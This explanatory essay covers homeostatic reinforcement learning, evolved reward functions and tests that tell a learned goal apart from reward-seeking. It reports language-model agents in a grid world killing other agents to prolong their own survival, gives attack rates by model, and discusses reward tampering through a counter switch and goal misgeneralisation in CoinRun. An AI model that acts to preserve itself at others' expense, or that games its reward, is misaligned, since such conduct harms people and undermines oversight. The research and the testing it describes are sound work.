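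Yoshida tested the reward on a 3-by-3 grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent had a battery that lost 1% per step and gained 5% from food. The agent's chance of surviving a step was 100% with the battery at 60%, about 90% at 50% or 70%, and 67% at 40% or 80%. Eating poison halved the agent's chance of surviving that step. The agent did not know at first which object was food, and eating food never gave it a positive reward. It learned by a model-free method similar to Q-learning.

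An agent that chose its actions at random could not live for more than 25 steps. The trained agent's typical lifetime grew well beyond that during training. In tests between rounds of training, it kept its battery near 60%, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero.

The forager could be described equally well as seeking food or as keeping itself alive. The battery in Yoshida's experiment separates these descriptions because overcharging it endangers the agent. An agent that simply sought food would keep eating and die, but the trained agent regulated its battery. However, its reward was exactly a measure of how likely it was to survive, so the experiment can't distinguish seeking survival from seeking reward. A policy that had merely attached a value to "eat" at each battery level would also regulate the battery.

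### Reward for meeting a need

An animal doesn't have access to its probability of survival, but it does have signals of hunger, thirst and temperature. *Homeostasis* is the regulation of such internal conditions within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn it into a reward. They describe the body by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a target h*. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its targets:

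D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For example, a forager might need only energy, with a target of 10 and both n and m set to 1. At energy 6, its drive is 4. A meal that adds 3 takes it to 9, which lowers the drive to 1 and gives a reward of +3. At energy 9, the same meal takes it to 12, which raises the drive from 1 to 2 and gives a reward of −1. Whether the meal is good or bad depends on the forager's energy level, not on a label from the designer.

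With these settings, a forager at energy 3 also gets a reward of 3 from the meal, so food is no more rewarding in extreme hunger than in moderate hunger. Keramati and Gutkin make it more rewarding in extreme hunger by choosing n greater than m and m greater than 1. With n at 4 and m at 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the target, so the meal gives a reward of 49 − 16 = 33 at energy 3 and 16 − 1 = 15 at energy 6.

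The same curve makes the forager cautious. At energy 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 earns a reward of 27, while a 50% chance of a meal of 6, and otherwise nothing, earns 18 on average. A forager rewarded for the amount it ate would be indifferent between the two.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that maximises this reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its targets over time, provided that later rewards count for less. One can see why by adding up the discounted rewards of an endless life. The terms rearrange to

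D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent's starting state fixes D₀, so the agent can increase the total only by making later drives smaller. If γ were 1, the rewards over any fixed period would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that nearly starved and then recovered would score the same as one that was comfortable throughout.

They also simulated an experiment with alcohol, which lowers an animal's body temperature. Rats that receive a signal before each injection gradually learn to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent could respond to the signal by warming itself or doing nothing. Over repeated trials it learned to warm itself, because this kept its temperature closer to the target across the whole day. When the signal came without alcohol, the agent still warmed itself and overshot the target, as real rats do. It adjusted its behaviour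 to a future need, but relied on a learned association that could be wrong.

Rewarding an agent for reducing a need doesn't necessarily reward it for surviving. Suppose the forager is at energy 6, with no food in reach, and dies at 0. With n and m at 1, its reward will be −1 at each of the next six steps as its drive rises from 4 to 10. If it could walk off a cliff instead, it would lose no reward, since the drive covers only energy. The designer would have to add a penalty for death, or include injury among the body's needs, to give it a reason to avoid the cliff.

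### Preferences that change with need

These early models had few situations and actions. Later researchers combined the same kind of reward with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, and with agents that have to learn how to move their bodies. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several rewards based on internal needs and found that the change in drive worked best.

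In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. It lived in a walled space with ten red and ten blue food balls. It had two nutrient levels, each with a target of 0, and died if either went above 1 or below −1. Eating a red ball raised one level by 0.1, and eating a blue ball raised the other by the same amount. Without food, both levels fell, and an animal that started at its targets would starve after nearly 6,700 steps, or about five and a half minutes of simulated time.

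The reward was 100 times the reduction in squared distance between the two nutrient levels and their targets, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using the joints' motors. It had no term for walking or food. After training, the animals walked to the balls and ate them, and they tended to choose the colour that supplied the nutrient they were short of. The policy receives both nutrient levels as inputs, so this preference can reverse from one meal to the next without a change in the parameters.

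Some animals had a different metabolism, in which a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. They received the same reward function but ate only when they were short of both nutrients. In each case, the animals learned eating habits suited to their bodies, and their long-term diets resembled patterns biologists have observed in locusts.

The team then froze the parameters and gave all balls the same mixture of nutrients, whatever their colour. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, animals that were short of blue overate red by more than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues think the animals probably kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, and so got mostly red nutrient, which they already had too much of.

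The animals may have learned to approach blue balls when short of blue, rather than to correct the shortage. Or they may have been trying to correct it with a false belief about what blue balls contain. An animal with a working memory could have noticed that blue balls were raising the wrong level and changed its behaviour. These animals' network had no memory of earlier steps, so they couldn't have noticed even if they had been pursuing the right outcome. Their preferences changed with their needs and required no retraining to do so, but they used only means that had worked in training.

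Other simulations have more needs and dangers. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* applies the method to Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. The agent was rewarded only for keeping its body in balance, and it learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. The Minecraft collector had learned neither to eat nor to build shelters. The games and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a likely reason for the difference is that the Crafter agent's reward changed as soon as its needs did, whereas the collector would have had to discover that meeting its needs led to more items later.

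*EVAAA* (Sungwoo Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-dimensional survival world in which an agent has to regulate its food, water, body temperature and damage. The training levels introduce obstacles, predators and a cycle of day and night. Separate tests directly examine whether a need can guide the agent's behaviour in situations it hasn't met, such as a choice between two resources when it needs one more than the other.

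Of three algorithms, the model-based Dreamer survived longest at every level, while the two model-free ones could handle only the easiest. Eight human players succeeded almost every time in the unfamiliar tests and did far better than any agent. Training on harder levels didn't reliably improve an agent's choice between two resources. Agents that couldn't sense their own internal quantities failed to learn at all, so the successful policies depended on those quantities.

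Some agents also learned to end their own lives. They had trained on a level where food appeared in only one randomly chosen region, and when they later failed to find food in a maze, they ended the episode and got a fresh start. Lee and colleagues describe one version of their reward as the negative of the body's distance from its targets, so it is never above 0. Such a reward can make an early death the better outcome for an agent that expects to stay hungry, though the exact cause of the behavior is uncertain.

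### Language models in a world of limited energy

In 2025, several of the most widely discussed claims about survival in AI concerned language models rather than agents trained in survival worlds. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each energy source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy.

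The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive, reproduce or do anything else. When resources were plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced until the experimenters had to worry about the cost of running them.

In a harsher experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent could only postpone its death by killing the other, but neither knew that no food would appear. In some trials, the experimenters added one sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps, either by a safe path or across a poison zone that would kill them soon after they entered it.

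| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
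| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

These models responded to survival pressure in different ways. Five of the eight never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials under the standard prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time but always obeyed the order to cross the poison, which would be odd for an agent that put its own survival first.

The percentages may also come from as few as six trials each, since all of them are multiples of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% was a drop from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The poison result may not show a survival goal, because an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure could refuse to cross simply to avoid failing its task.

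GPT-4o attacked less often once it was told that the situation was a game, and Masumori and Ikegami argue that this suggests a genuine survival instinct. But a model that produced whatever behaviour suited the story would also act differently when told it was a game.

That second explanation is hard to exclude because language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, in which people facing starvation almost always want to live. The prompt contained many reminders of such writing, including statements that agents could "die" and "kill" and an age reported as "steps survived". Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference. One agent with plenty of energy wrote about maintaining "colony viability", although the prompt had not mentioned a colony. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human text, and leave open whether it reflects real goals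 or sophisticated pattern matching.

The simulation could not have produced a survival instinct, because it involved no training. It gave no reward, and an agent's death did not change the model's parameters. At most, the experiment reveals tendencies the models already had. Those tendencies matter to anyone who puts such a model in charge of something, but they are not evidence that survival pressure creates goals. The simulated four-legged animals are far less capable, but they are better evidence on that question because they started with random parameters and were never trained on text about hunger.

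A better controlled experiment with language models would keep the rules but change the vocabulary. Energy could become an unnamed counter, and an agent whose counter ran out could stop receiving turns. If GPT-4o still attacked as often, familiar stories about starvation would be a less likely explanation. But the model could still recognise the situation from the human text it was trained on.

### What the designer still decides

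An ordinary score gives a berry the same reward whatever state the agent is in. If the reward is tied to a body's needs, the value of each thing depends on the agent's condition, so a successful agent has to eat when hungry, drink when thirsty and stop when it has had enough. Experimenters can test for this by changing only the need and seeing whether the agent goes somewhere else in the same scene. An agent that does so is closer to having a learned goal than one that always approaches food, although the problem with the blue balls suggests that such a goal can be narrow.

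Researchers in this field often make stronger claims. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, say that their approach doesn't need a reward system defined outside the agent's body. *EVAAA* describes its agents as able to "generate goals autonomously". This is fair if it means that nobody told the agent to look for water at a particular moment, but the designer still wrote the agent's body.

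In the experiment with the four-legged animals, the animals learned to regulate themselves, but the designers chose the two nutrients, their targets, how fast they ran down and the limits beyond which the animal died. The designers also added penalties unrelated to nutrition, for bad posture and wasted effort. As they raised the blue nutrient's weight to as much as 16 times the red one's, the animals increasingly let their red level drift.

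The mathematics doesn't require the needs to have anything to do with survival. A designer could give the forager a target of ten pebbles in its bag and reward it for getting closer to ten. It would collect pebbles when it had too few and drop some when it had too many, just as it would regulate its energy, but running out of pebbles wouldn't harm it. Energy is connected to survival by another rule the designer wrote, which removes the agent when its energy reaches zero. Philosophers dispute whether this simulated death gives the agent a real stake in anything, but a program that never dies could learn the same regulation.

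Survival pressure also doesn't have to compete with a designer's purpose. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* (2026), a press release about later work by the EVAAA team, gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends its work when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level. The rover protects itself because it can't finish the mission if it breaks. The team also warns against treating internal regulation as a sign of consciousness, since robots already monitor their batteries and no one thinks they feel hungry.

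An agent could also care about the readings of its body's state instead of the state itself. People can suppress hunger with a drug and still starve. The switch test for the reward counter would also work for this, using a switch that made the forager's energy gauge read 10 while its real energy kept falling. An agent that pursued a full gauge would press the switch and die. In the simulations with nutrients, the policy receives the same numbers that determine the reward and when the animal dies, so this test would first require giving the animal a gauge that can be wrong.

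## Simulated populations in which the reward function evolves

The agents with simulated bodies had reward functions that a person wrote in advance. Some researchers let the reward function evolve instead. They give each agent in a population a slightly different one, let the agents live, breed and die, and see which reward functions remain after a few hundred generations.

### Two loops

Suppose the forager lives in such a population. It is born with two numbers, the reward it gets for eating a berry and the reward it gets for picking up a stone. During its life it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, so a forager with a high reward for stones learns to collect stones. Its offspring inherit the two numbers, with small random mutations, but nothing it learned. Foragers need energy to breed and only berries supply it, so those with a high reward for stones tend to starve before they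 breed.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this arrangement as two loops. In the inner loop, agents learn to get the rewards they were born with. In the outer loop, selection and mutation determine the reward functions of the next generation. Small differences in fitness add up quickly in the outer loop. If berry-lovers leave 1.1 surviving offspring on average and stone-lovers leave 0.9, and both start out equally common, then after 20 generations the berry-lovers will outnumber the stone-lovers by

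(1.1 / 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 55 to 1

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why an agent has to inherit some of its evaluations. To learn, an agent needs a standard for whether a change in behaviour is an improvement. If it learned that standard too, it would have needed an earlier standard to learn it, and so on. De Font-Reaulx's regress about terminal goals has the same form, and inheriting some evaluations is one way to stop it.

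Batali and Grundy also evolved evaluation functions, in abstract worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The successful functions estimated fitness fairly accurately but with systematic distortions, which often led to better-adapted behaviour than accurate estimates would have.

### Inherited teachers

The best-known early simulation is in Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Each agent had two neural networks and inherited the starting weights of both. The action network selected the agent's behaviour and changed during its life. The evaluation network stayed fixed from birth and rated the agent's situation, and these ratings trained the action network. Populations that both learned and evolved tended to last longest. Those that only learned came second, and those that only evolved did worse.

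Over many generations, some of the inherited evaluations became worse. Agents evolved action networks that evaded carnivores from birth, so they no longer needed to learn this. Mutations that spoiled the evaluation of carnivores then did little harm and could accumulate. Ackley and Littman describe the good action network as shielding the bad evaluation network from selection. These agents avoid carnivores very well, even though their reward functions don't favor doing so.

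Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, found that inheriting behaviour can be a handicap when the effects of actions change between generations. Their agents had to keep an internal level, such as energy, near its target. Some inherited a reward function for changes in that level and learned which actions to take. Others inherited the value of each action directly and did not learn. As long as each action kept the same effect, both kinds could evolve to do the simplest version of the task perfectly. The experimenters then reversed the effects in every generation, so an action that had raised the level by 0.1 now lowered it by 0.1. The agents with inherited rewards coped, while the fitness of the others stayed low and unstable.

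The target was the same in every generation, but the actions needed to reach it changed, so it made sense for agents to inherit the target and learn how to reach it. This is close to the definition of a learned goal, except that the actions varied only across generations, so each individual had to learn just one set.

An inherited teaching signal may also not describe anything an agent would benefit from pursuing. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, describe a small wheeled robot that had to find an invisible target in an arena. The arena's walls were either dark, and detectable only from about 1 cm away, or bright, and detectable from 6 cm. One network drove the wheels. A second, inherited network produced a motor command for each sensor reading, and learning shifted the first network's outputs towards those commands.

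Robots that could learn performed worse at birth than robots from a population that had evolved without learning, but better once they had learned. Each learning robot inherited a teaching network, whose outputs trained the network that drove the wheels. Performance fell when the experimenters let the teaching network control the wheels directly, and learning failed when they gave the driving network random starting weights. The teaching network's outputs were useful only as corrections to the particular driving network that had evolved with it, and did not describe what the robot was trying to do.

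### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues, whose thirsty agents did best with a penalty for thirst, built a general theory around this kind of mismatch. They define the *optimal reward function* for an agent as

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, h is the history of a lifetime of learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over lifetimes and over the environments the agent might be born into. R includes a function that rewards the agent with fitness as it accumulates. The optimal reward can therefore never do worse than using fitness as the reward, and the theory is interesting when the optimal reward does better.

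In one experiment, two boxes stood in randomly chosen corners of a 6-by-6 grid. The agent gained one unit of fitness each time it ate. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step. In the harder version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it could not gain any fitness in the first half of its life.

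Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for the harder version gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. A hungry agent got −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. This small difference was enough to make agents spend half their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn this. Under some other reward functions, agents opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

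For the first 10,000 steps, such an agent can't be opening boxes in order to eat, because it has never eaten and can't have learned to connect boxes with food. Opening boxes is instrumental to its fitness, but in the agent's own learning it is rewarding in itself. A biologist would probably call it play. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that there is no sharp line between rewards for play and rewards for food, because both are only predictors of reproductive success, though food is a more direct one.

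The mismatch exists because the learner is limited, and these agents' lives are too short for them to discover everything from fitness alone. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also values things like eating and sex. The simulated bird fits this account, because a substitute reward stopped helping it once it could see everything and plan far enough ahead.

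In these experiments, a program went through a list of reward functions and recorded the fitness each produced, as measured by a fitness function the experimenters had written. No agents reproduced or died, so this wasn't evolution in the ordinary sense.

### Food, movement and poison

A simulation doesn't need an explicit fitness function if births and deaths depend on what happens in the simulated world. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, built one in which round agents searched a walled space for food. Eating gave an agent 1 unit of energy, while staying alive and moving used energy. Agents with little energy were more likely to die at each step, and those with plenty were more likely to have a child. The child received 40% of its parent's energy and inherited the parent's reward function with mutations. Its neural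 network started with random weights, so it had to learn how to behave from scratch.

The reward at each step was

r = w(food) × items eaten + 0.01 × w(move) × force used

Both weights started close to 0 in the first generation, so agents began with almost no preferences. Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight on food to become positive and the weight on movement to become negative, which would work like fatigue. They ran the simulation five times, and each run lasted about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

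The weight on food became positive in all five runs, usually above 4. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two, even though moving wastes energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have not yet eaten anything and would otherwise have no reason to explore.

Agents ate about once every 1,000 steps but could earn reward for moving at every step. An agent with equal weights on food and movement would therefore get several times as much reward from moving as from eating, even if it used only half its strength. Anyone who inferred that agent's goals from its reward function would conclude that its main goal was to move and that eating was a minor one. The agents survived because moving happened to bring them to food.

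When Kanagawa and Doya periodically moved the food supply from one corner to another, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was so dense that agents ate 4.5 times as much per step, the weight on food stayed small. A stronger appetite gives an agent little advantage if almost any agent can find enough to eat.

Other runs added a second kind of food. A poor food gave only 0.2 units of energy, and the weight on it ranged from mainly negative to positive. A poisonous food reduced the agents' energy, yet its weight was positive in most runs, though smaller than the weight on normal food. The agents could tell the foods apart by sight, so mistaking poison for normal food doesn't explain the positive weight.

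Chance might explain why the weight on poison came out positive. In population genetics, as a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a trait changes the number of offspring by a smaller proportion than one over the population size. The baseline population was about 130 to 150, so chance would outweigh selection for any effect below roughly 0.7%. Kanagawa and Doya also ran only a handful of simulations of each kind. If the sign of the weight on poison were a coin toss, there would be a 19% chance of it being positive in at least four of five runs. The weight on normal food is much harder to attribute to chance, since it repeatedly became large and positive.

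### Fear and company

Kanagawa and Doya's second study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), added predators that hunted the other agents. Both species evolved reward weights for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing a predator. The closer the animal in view, the larger the reward or penalty. For example, a prey agent with a weight of −20 for seeing a predator would lose 1 unit of reward per step while a predator was halfway up the closeness scale. Kanagawa and Doya call such a negative weight "fear".

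In some runs, most of the prey evolved fear of predators. In two of the five runs, however, most prey evolved a *positive* reward for seeing predators and a strong reward for seeing other prey. One of the other runs contained both types. About 5 million steps in, its prey split into two family lines, whose inherited reward functions led them to survive in different ways. One line gathered in groups and showed little fear of predators, while the other kept apart and turned away when a predator came close. The solitary line overtook the sociable one after 8 million steps.

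It's less clear that the fearful prey were trying to escape. They could see only the 120 degrees in front of them, and the penalty applied only to predators in view, so a prey agent could end the penalty by turning its back without moving away. Kanagawa and Doya measured avoidance by how sharply prey turned when a predator was near, but prey would turn both to run away and to look away. A better test would be to give prey a view behind them, or put a screen between them and the predator, and measure the distance they kept.

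Prey evolved more fear and more liking for company when predators had wider mouths and could catch them more easily. In one set of runs, however, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pits that cost an agent 10 units of energy, and agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits in all five of the runs in which the population survived. Agents ate the food elsewhere, so what remained was concentrated around the pits. Approaching them was a reasonable gamble, although many agents died there.

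When predators had wide mouths, the weight on eating in their reward function became negative in most runs. They received negative reward for catching prey, even though prey was their only food. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept predators from wiping out their food supply, as happened in a run where predators with a strong appetite went extinct. That explanation is incomplete, because a greedy predator in a restrained population should have more offspring than its neighbours until the prey run out. Luck is again a serious alternative, because the predator population averaged only about 22 and went through about 50 generations, compared with nearly 500 for the prey.

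Extinctions also weaken some of the comparisons. In the setting with the most food, fewer prey were afraid of predators, but this result counts only the 5 of 13 runs that survived. If fearful populations were more or less likely than others to die out in that setting, the surviving runs would be misleading.

### Rewards that change, and learning without reward

DeepMind used a related method in 2019 to train agents for capture the flag, a team game in which each side tries to steal the other's flag. A win or loss at the end of a match gives an agent very little to learn from, so each agent also learned from its own internal rewards for events during play, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. DeepMind replaced agents that won too rarely with altered copies of better ones. Unlike in the simulations with births and deaths, the copies included the trained network as well as the internal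 rewards, so skills passed from one agent to the next. Selection also followed the designers' wishes much more closely, because DeepMind chose winning as the criterion.

In all these cases, an agent kept roughly the same reward function throughout its life. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), a method that changes an agent's rewards during its life. The agents lived in a simple ecosystem that threatened their survival unless they changed their behaviour. Without anyone adjusting their rewards, they gave up a behaviour that their initial rewards encouraged but that turned out to harm them, did more of what helped, and responded appropriately to new objects. Sripada would rightly say that the updating rule is itself a fixed standard that the agent can't choose, but the rule isn't specific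 to any particular object or behaviour.

*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that evolution in the outer loop can also move a species beyond learning from reward. A single reward number carries little information about what an agent should change. Occasionally, a mutation lets other information affect learning. Selection keeps the mutation if the resulting bias helps, and over many generations the species depends less and less on reward. If that happened, a capable learner might have no reward signal at all, so it would make no sense to ask whether it pursues reward.

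Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulate large populations of agents that have no rewards or learning objectives. The populations change only through reproduction, mutation and natural selection, as the agents reshape their surroundings and one another's circumstances. Reward-seeking therefore can't explain what these agents do, but they might still have only habits, because selection can favour a useful reflex just as training can.

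*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* aligns the reward with fitness instead of evolving it, so agents improve through learning alone. This takes less computing time than running separate loops for evolution and learning, but a person again has to design the reward.

### What the experimenter still chooses

The designer objection assumes that the designer chooses the reward. In the studies by Kanagawa and Doya, this is false in the ordinary sense, because they chose neither the sign nor the size of any weight. They were surprised when agents evolved a liking for poison, and the reward for moving also contradicted their expectations. It would be odd to say that an agent was serving its designers' purpose by chasing something they had expected it to avoid.

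The objector can answer that the designers chose everything else. They decided what food does, what death depends on and how children inherit, and they tuned these rules so that the simulation would work. When they doubled the energy that movement used in the first study, the population died out in all ten test runs. Most importantly, they wrote the list of things that could be rewarding, which had two entries in the baseline version of the first study and four in the second. A prey agent could evolve a fear of predators because the reward formula had a term for predators, but it could not evolve a preference for a particular corner, or a reward for bringing its energy back to a target, because the formula had no term for either.

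This is a fair description of the experiments, but it doesn't restore the objection, which rests on a person having chosen the quantity that the agent increases. Someone who releases rabbits on an island and decides which plants grow there greatly influences what the rabbits' descendants will like to eat, but the descendants' hunger still isn't that person's purpose. The objection is stronger where people wrote the fitness function, as in the box experiment, or chose the criterion for copying, as in capture the flag.

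Death in these simulations is permanent, because a newborn never inherits its parent's network, but the agents do nothing to build or repair themselves.

An evolved reward helps much more in deciding whose goal it is than in deciding whether there is a goal at all. Within each lifetime, Kanagawa and Doya's agents learned with PPO, which used the evolved reward weights exactly as it would have used hand-written ones. An agent that approaches food can be described in the same competing ways as the forager, and knowing that its reward evolved doesn't help decide between them.

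### The parallel with human evolution

People are often cited as a real example of an evolved reward function. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people who want food, company, sex and status. Few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Turner uses this example to argue that selecting for reward need not produce an agent that wants reward.

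The parallel does support the general point that a process can select for an outcome for a very long time without producing creatures that pursue it. The simulations also support this, and they provide a more complete record because the experimenters know exactly what affects births and deaths. The agents that like the sight of a pit descend from lineages that selection favoured, but they have no concept of leaving descendants.

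The analogy with human evolution is weaker as a prediction about ordinary reinforcement learning. Evolution was the outer loop that shaped the reward system and the other equipment people are born with. When a designer writes the reward and trains one network, there is usually only an inner loop, and the closest human comparison is what a person learns in a lifetime. A child born with a liking for sweetness usually grows up wanting sweet things, which suggests that a learner comes to want something fairly close to what its reward system rewards, even if this is far from fitness. The child also seems to want the sweets more than the signal in its brain, which gives some support to Turner's conclusion by a different argument.

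Learning can also correct more than evolution can. Nolfi and Floreano point out that evolution gets one value for an entire life, the number of offspring, whereas a learner gets information from its senses throughout. Reinforcement learning can change a policy thousands of times during a single agent's training, so an error that reduces reward is less likely to persist. But more frequent correction doesn't help an agent distinguish two things that always occur together, such as redness and food on the forager's grid.

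Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so a desire for it could hardly have evolved. Samuelson and Swinkels' argument suggests that wanting descendants might have been the better design for a creature that understood enough. A simulated forager can see its reward counter, and a more capable system might know much about how people train it. The human case therefore gives no direct evidence about how selection affects creatures that can represent what it selects for.

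The timing of the comparison also matters. For most of human history, wanting sex and sweet food led fairly reliably to children and adequate nutrition. An observer who had watched only that period might have concluded that people were trying to maximise their descendants. Contraception and cheap sugar later let people satisfy those desires without the children or nutrition that had made them useful.

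## Behavioural tests that separate a learned goal from reward

Researchers can test what a trained agent's goal is by putting it in a situation where two descriptions of that goal predict different actions. Contraception and cheap sugar worked like accidental experiments of this kind on what people want.

### Three choices for the forager

On its training grid, the forager fits four descriptions equally well: it approaches red things, seeks food, keeps itself alive or seeks reward. Suppose training has stopped, so its parameters no longer change, but the reward counter keeps running. An experimenter puts the forager at a fork with one object at the end of each path, clears everything else from the grid, and takes away the second object as soon as the forager reaches the first. Three pairs of objects are enough to separate the four descriptions:

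- a blue berry, as nourishing and rewarding as a red one, or a red stone, which does nothing
- a grey charger, which gives 8 energy but no food or reward, or a red berry, with its usual 5 energy and 1 reward
- a grey switch, which adds 3 to the reward counter and does nothing else, or a red berry

| What guides the forager | Blue berry or red stone | Charger or red berry | Switch or red berry |
|---|---|---|---|
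| Red things | Stone | Berry | Berry |
| Food | Berry | Berry | Berry |
| Staying alive | Berry | Charger | Berry |
| Reward | Berry | Berry | Switch |

Clearing the grid of other berries matters because the charger's 3 extra units of energy give the forager three more steps of life. If there were more berries nearby, a forager that sought reward might use the charger to eat more of them later.

No single choice can show that a forager seeks food. A forager that seeks food will take the berry every time, but so will one that has learned to approach anything berry-shaped. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need to offer another choice, such as one between a wax berry and a bowl of porridge. These tests can only rule out explanations of the forager's behaviour that somebody has thought of.

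Pressing the switch is also clearer evidence of the forager's goal than ignoring it. If the forager kept pressing while a berry was in reach, it would be hard to describe as anything but a reward-seeker. A forager that ignored the switch might still care about reward but believe the counter only records it.

These tests work only if the forager knows what the new objects do. If it has never met a charger, it may walk past one even if it wants to survive. It has to learn about the objects without being retrained by reward. If the experimenter keeps rewarding it and updating its parameters while it practises, it will come to prefer whatever brings reward, and the test will measure the new training instead of the old goal. A policy with a memory could try each object once and use what it learned, and a planner could update its predictions while its values stayed fixed. The charger test isn't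 fair to a simple policy with neither ability. Researchers can do this more directly with language models, by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader wants.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists face the same problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food, or because seeing the lever now triggers a press. *Outcome devaluation* separates the two explanations by making the food less attractive and then checking whether the rat still presses the lever.

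*A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical procedure. Rats learned two actions, one that earned grain pellets and one that earned sugar pellets. They then had an hour of free access to one kind of pellet, enough to make them tired of it. Immediately afterwards, they spent ten minutes in the test chamber, where both actions were possible but neither produced food. A rat could therefore favour the action for the other food only by remembering which action had earned which food and taking into account how much it now wanted each. After the test, the experimenters offered both foods to check that the rats had lost interest in the one they had eaten freely.

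A full animal might also press less simply because it is full. To control for this, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared mice that had just drunk their fill of the flavour they worked for with the same mice after drinking a different flavour. An animal acting from habit would press equally in both cases. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, so their pressing was goal-directed by this standard.

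*Stimulus control of habits* shows why experimenters withhold food during the test. The experimenters gave some rats lithium chloride, which makes them ill, until they ate far fewer sugar pellets. In an unrewarded test, these rats pressed the lever about as much as rats that had received harmless salt. They pressed less than the others when pressing produced pellets again, so the rewarded test alone would not have revealed the habit.

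To run a devaluation test on the forager, an experimenter could make red berries poisonous, let the forager discover this in a separate enclosure, and then record whether it still walked towards red berries on the grid before it could eat any there. If it still walked towards them, it would be acting out of habit. If it stopped, it would be responding to an outcome, but its goal could be either food or reward, because poison that cut both its energy and its reward would deter it in either case.

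The simulated four-legged animals seem to pass a version of the devaluation test, because their choice of food changed with their needs. But they had met every combination of surplus and shortage during training, so a separate habit for each combination would have produced the same choices. A rat, by contrast, usually learns to press the lever while it is hungry for the food, and first faces the lever without that appetite during the test.

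### Agents that went after the wrong thing

Researchers began running such tests on deep reinforcement learning agents in the early 2020s. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was meant to teach.

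Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids monsters and lava, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It picked up the coin slightly more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced it a little. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to go for it.

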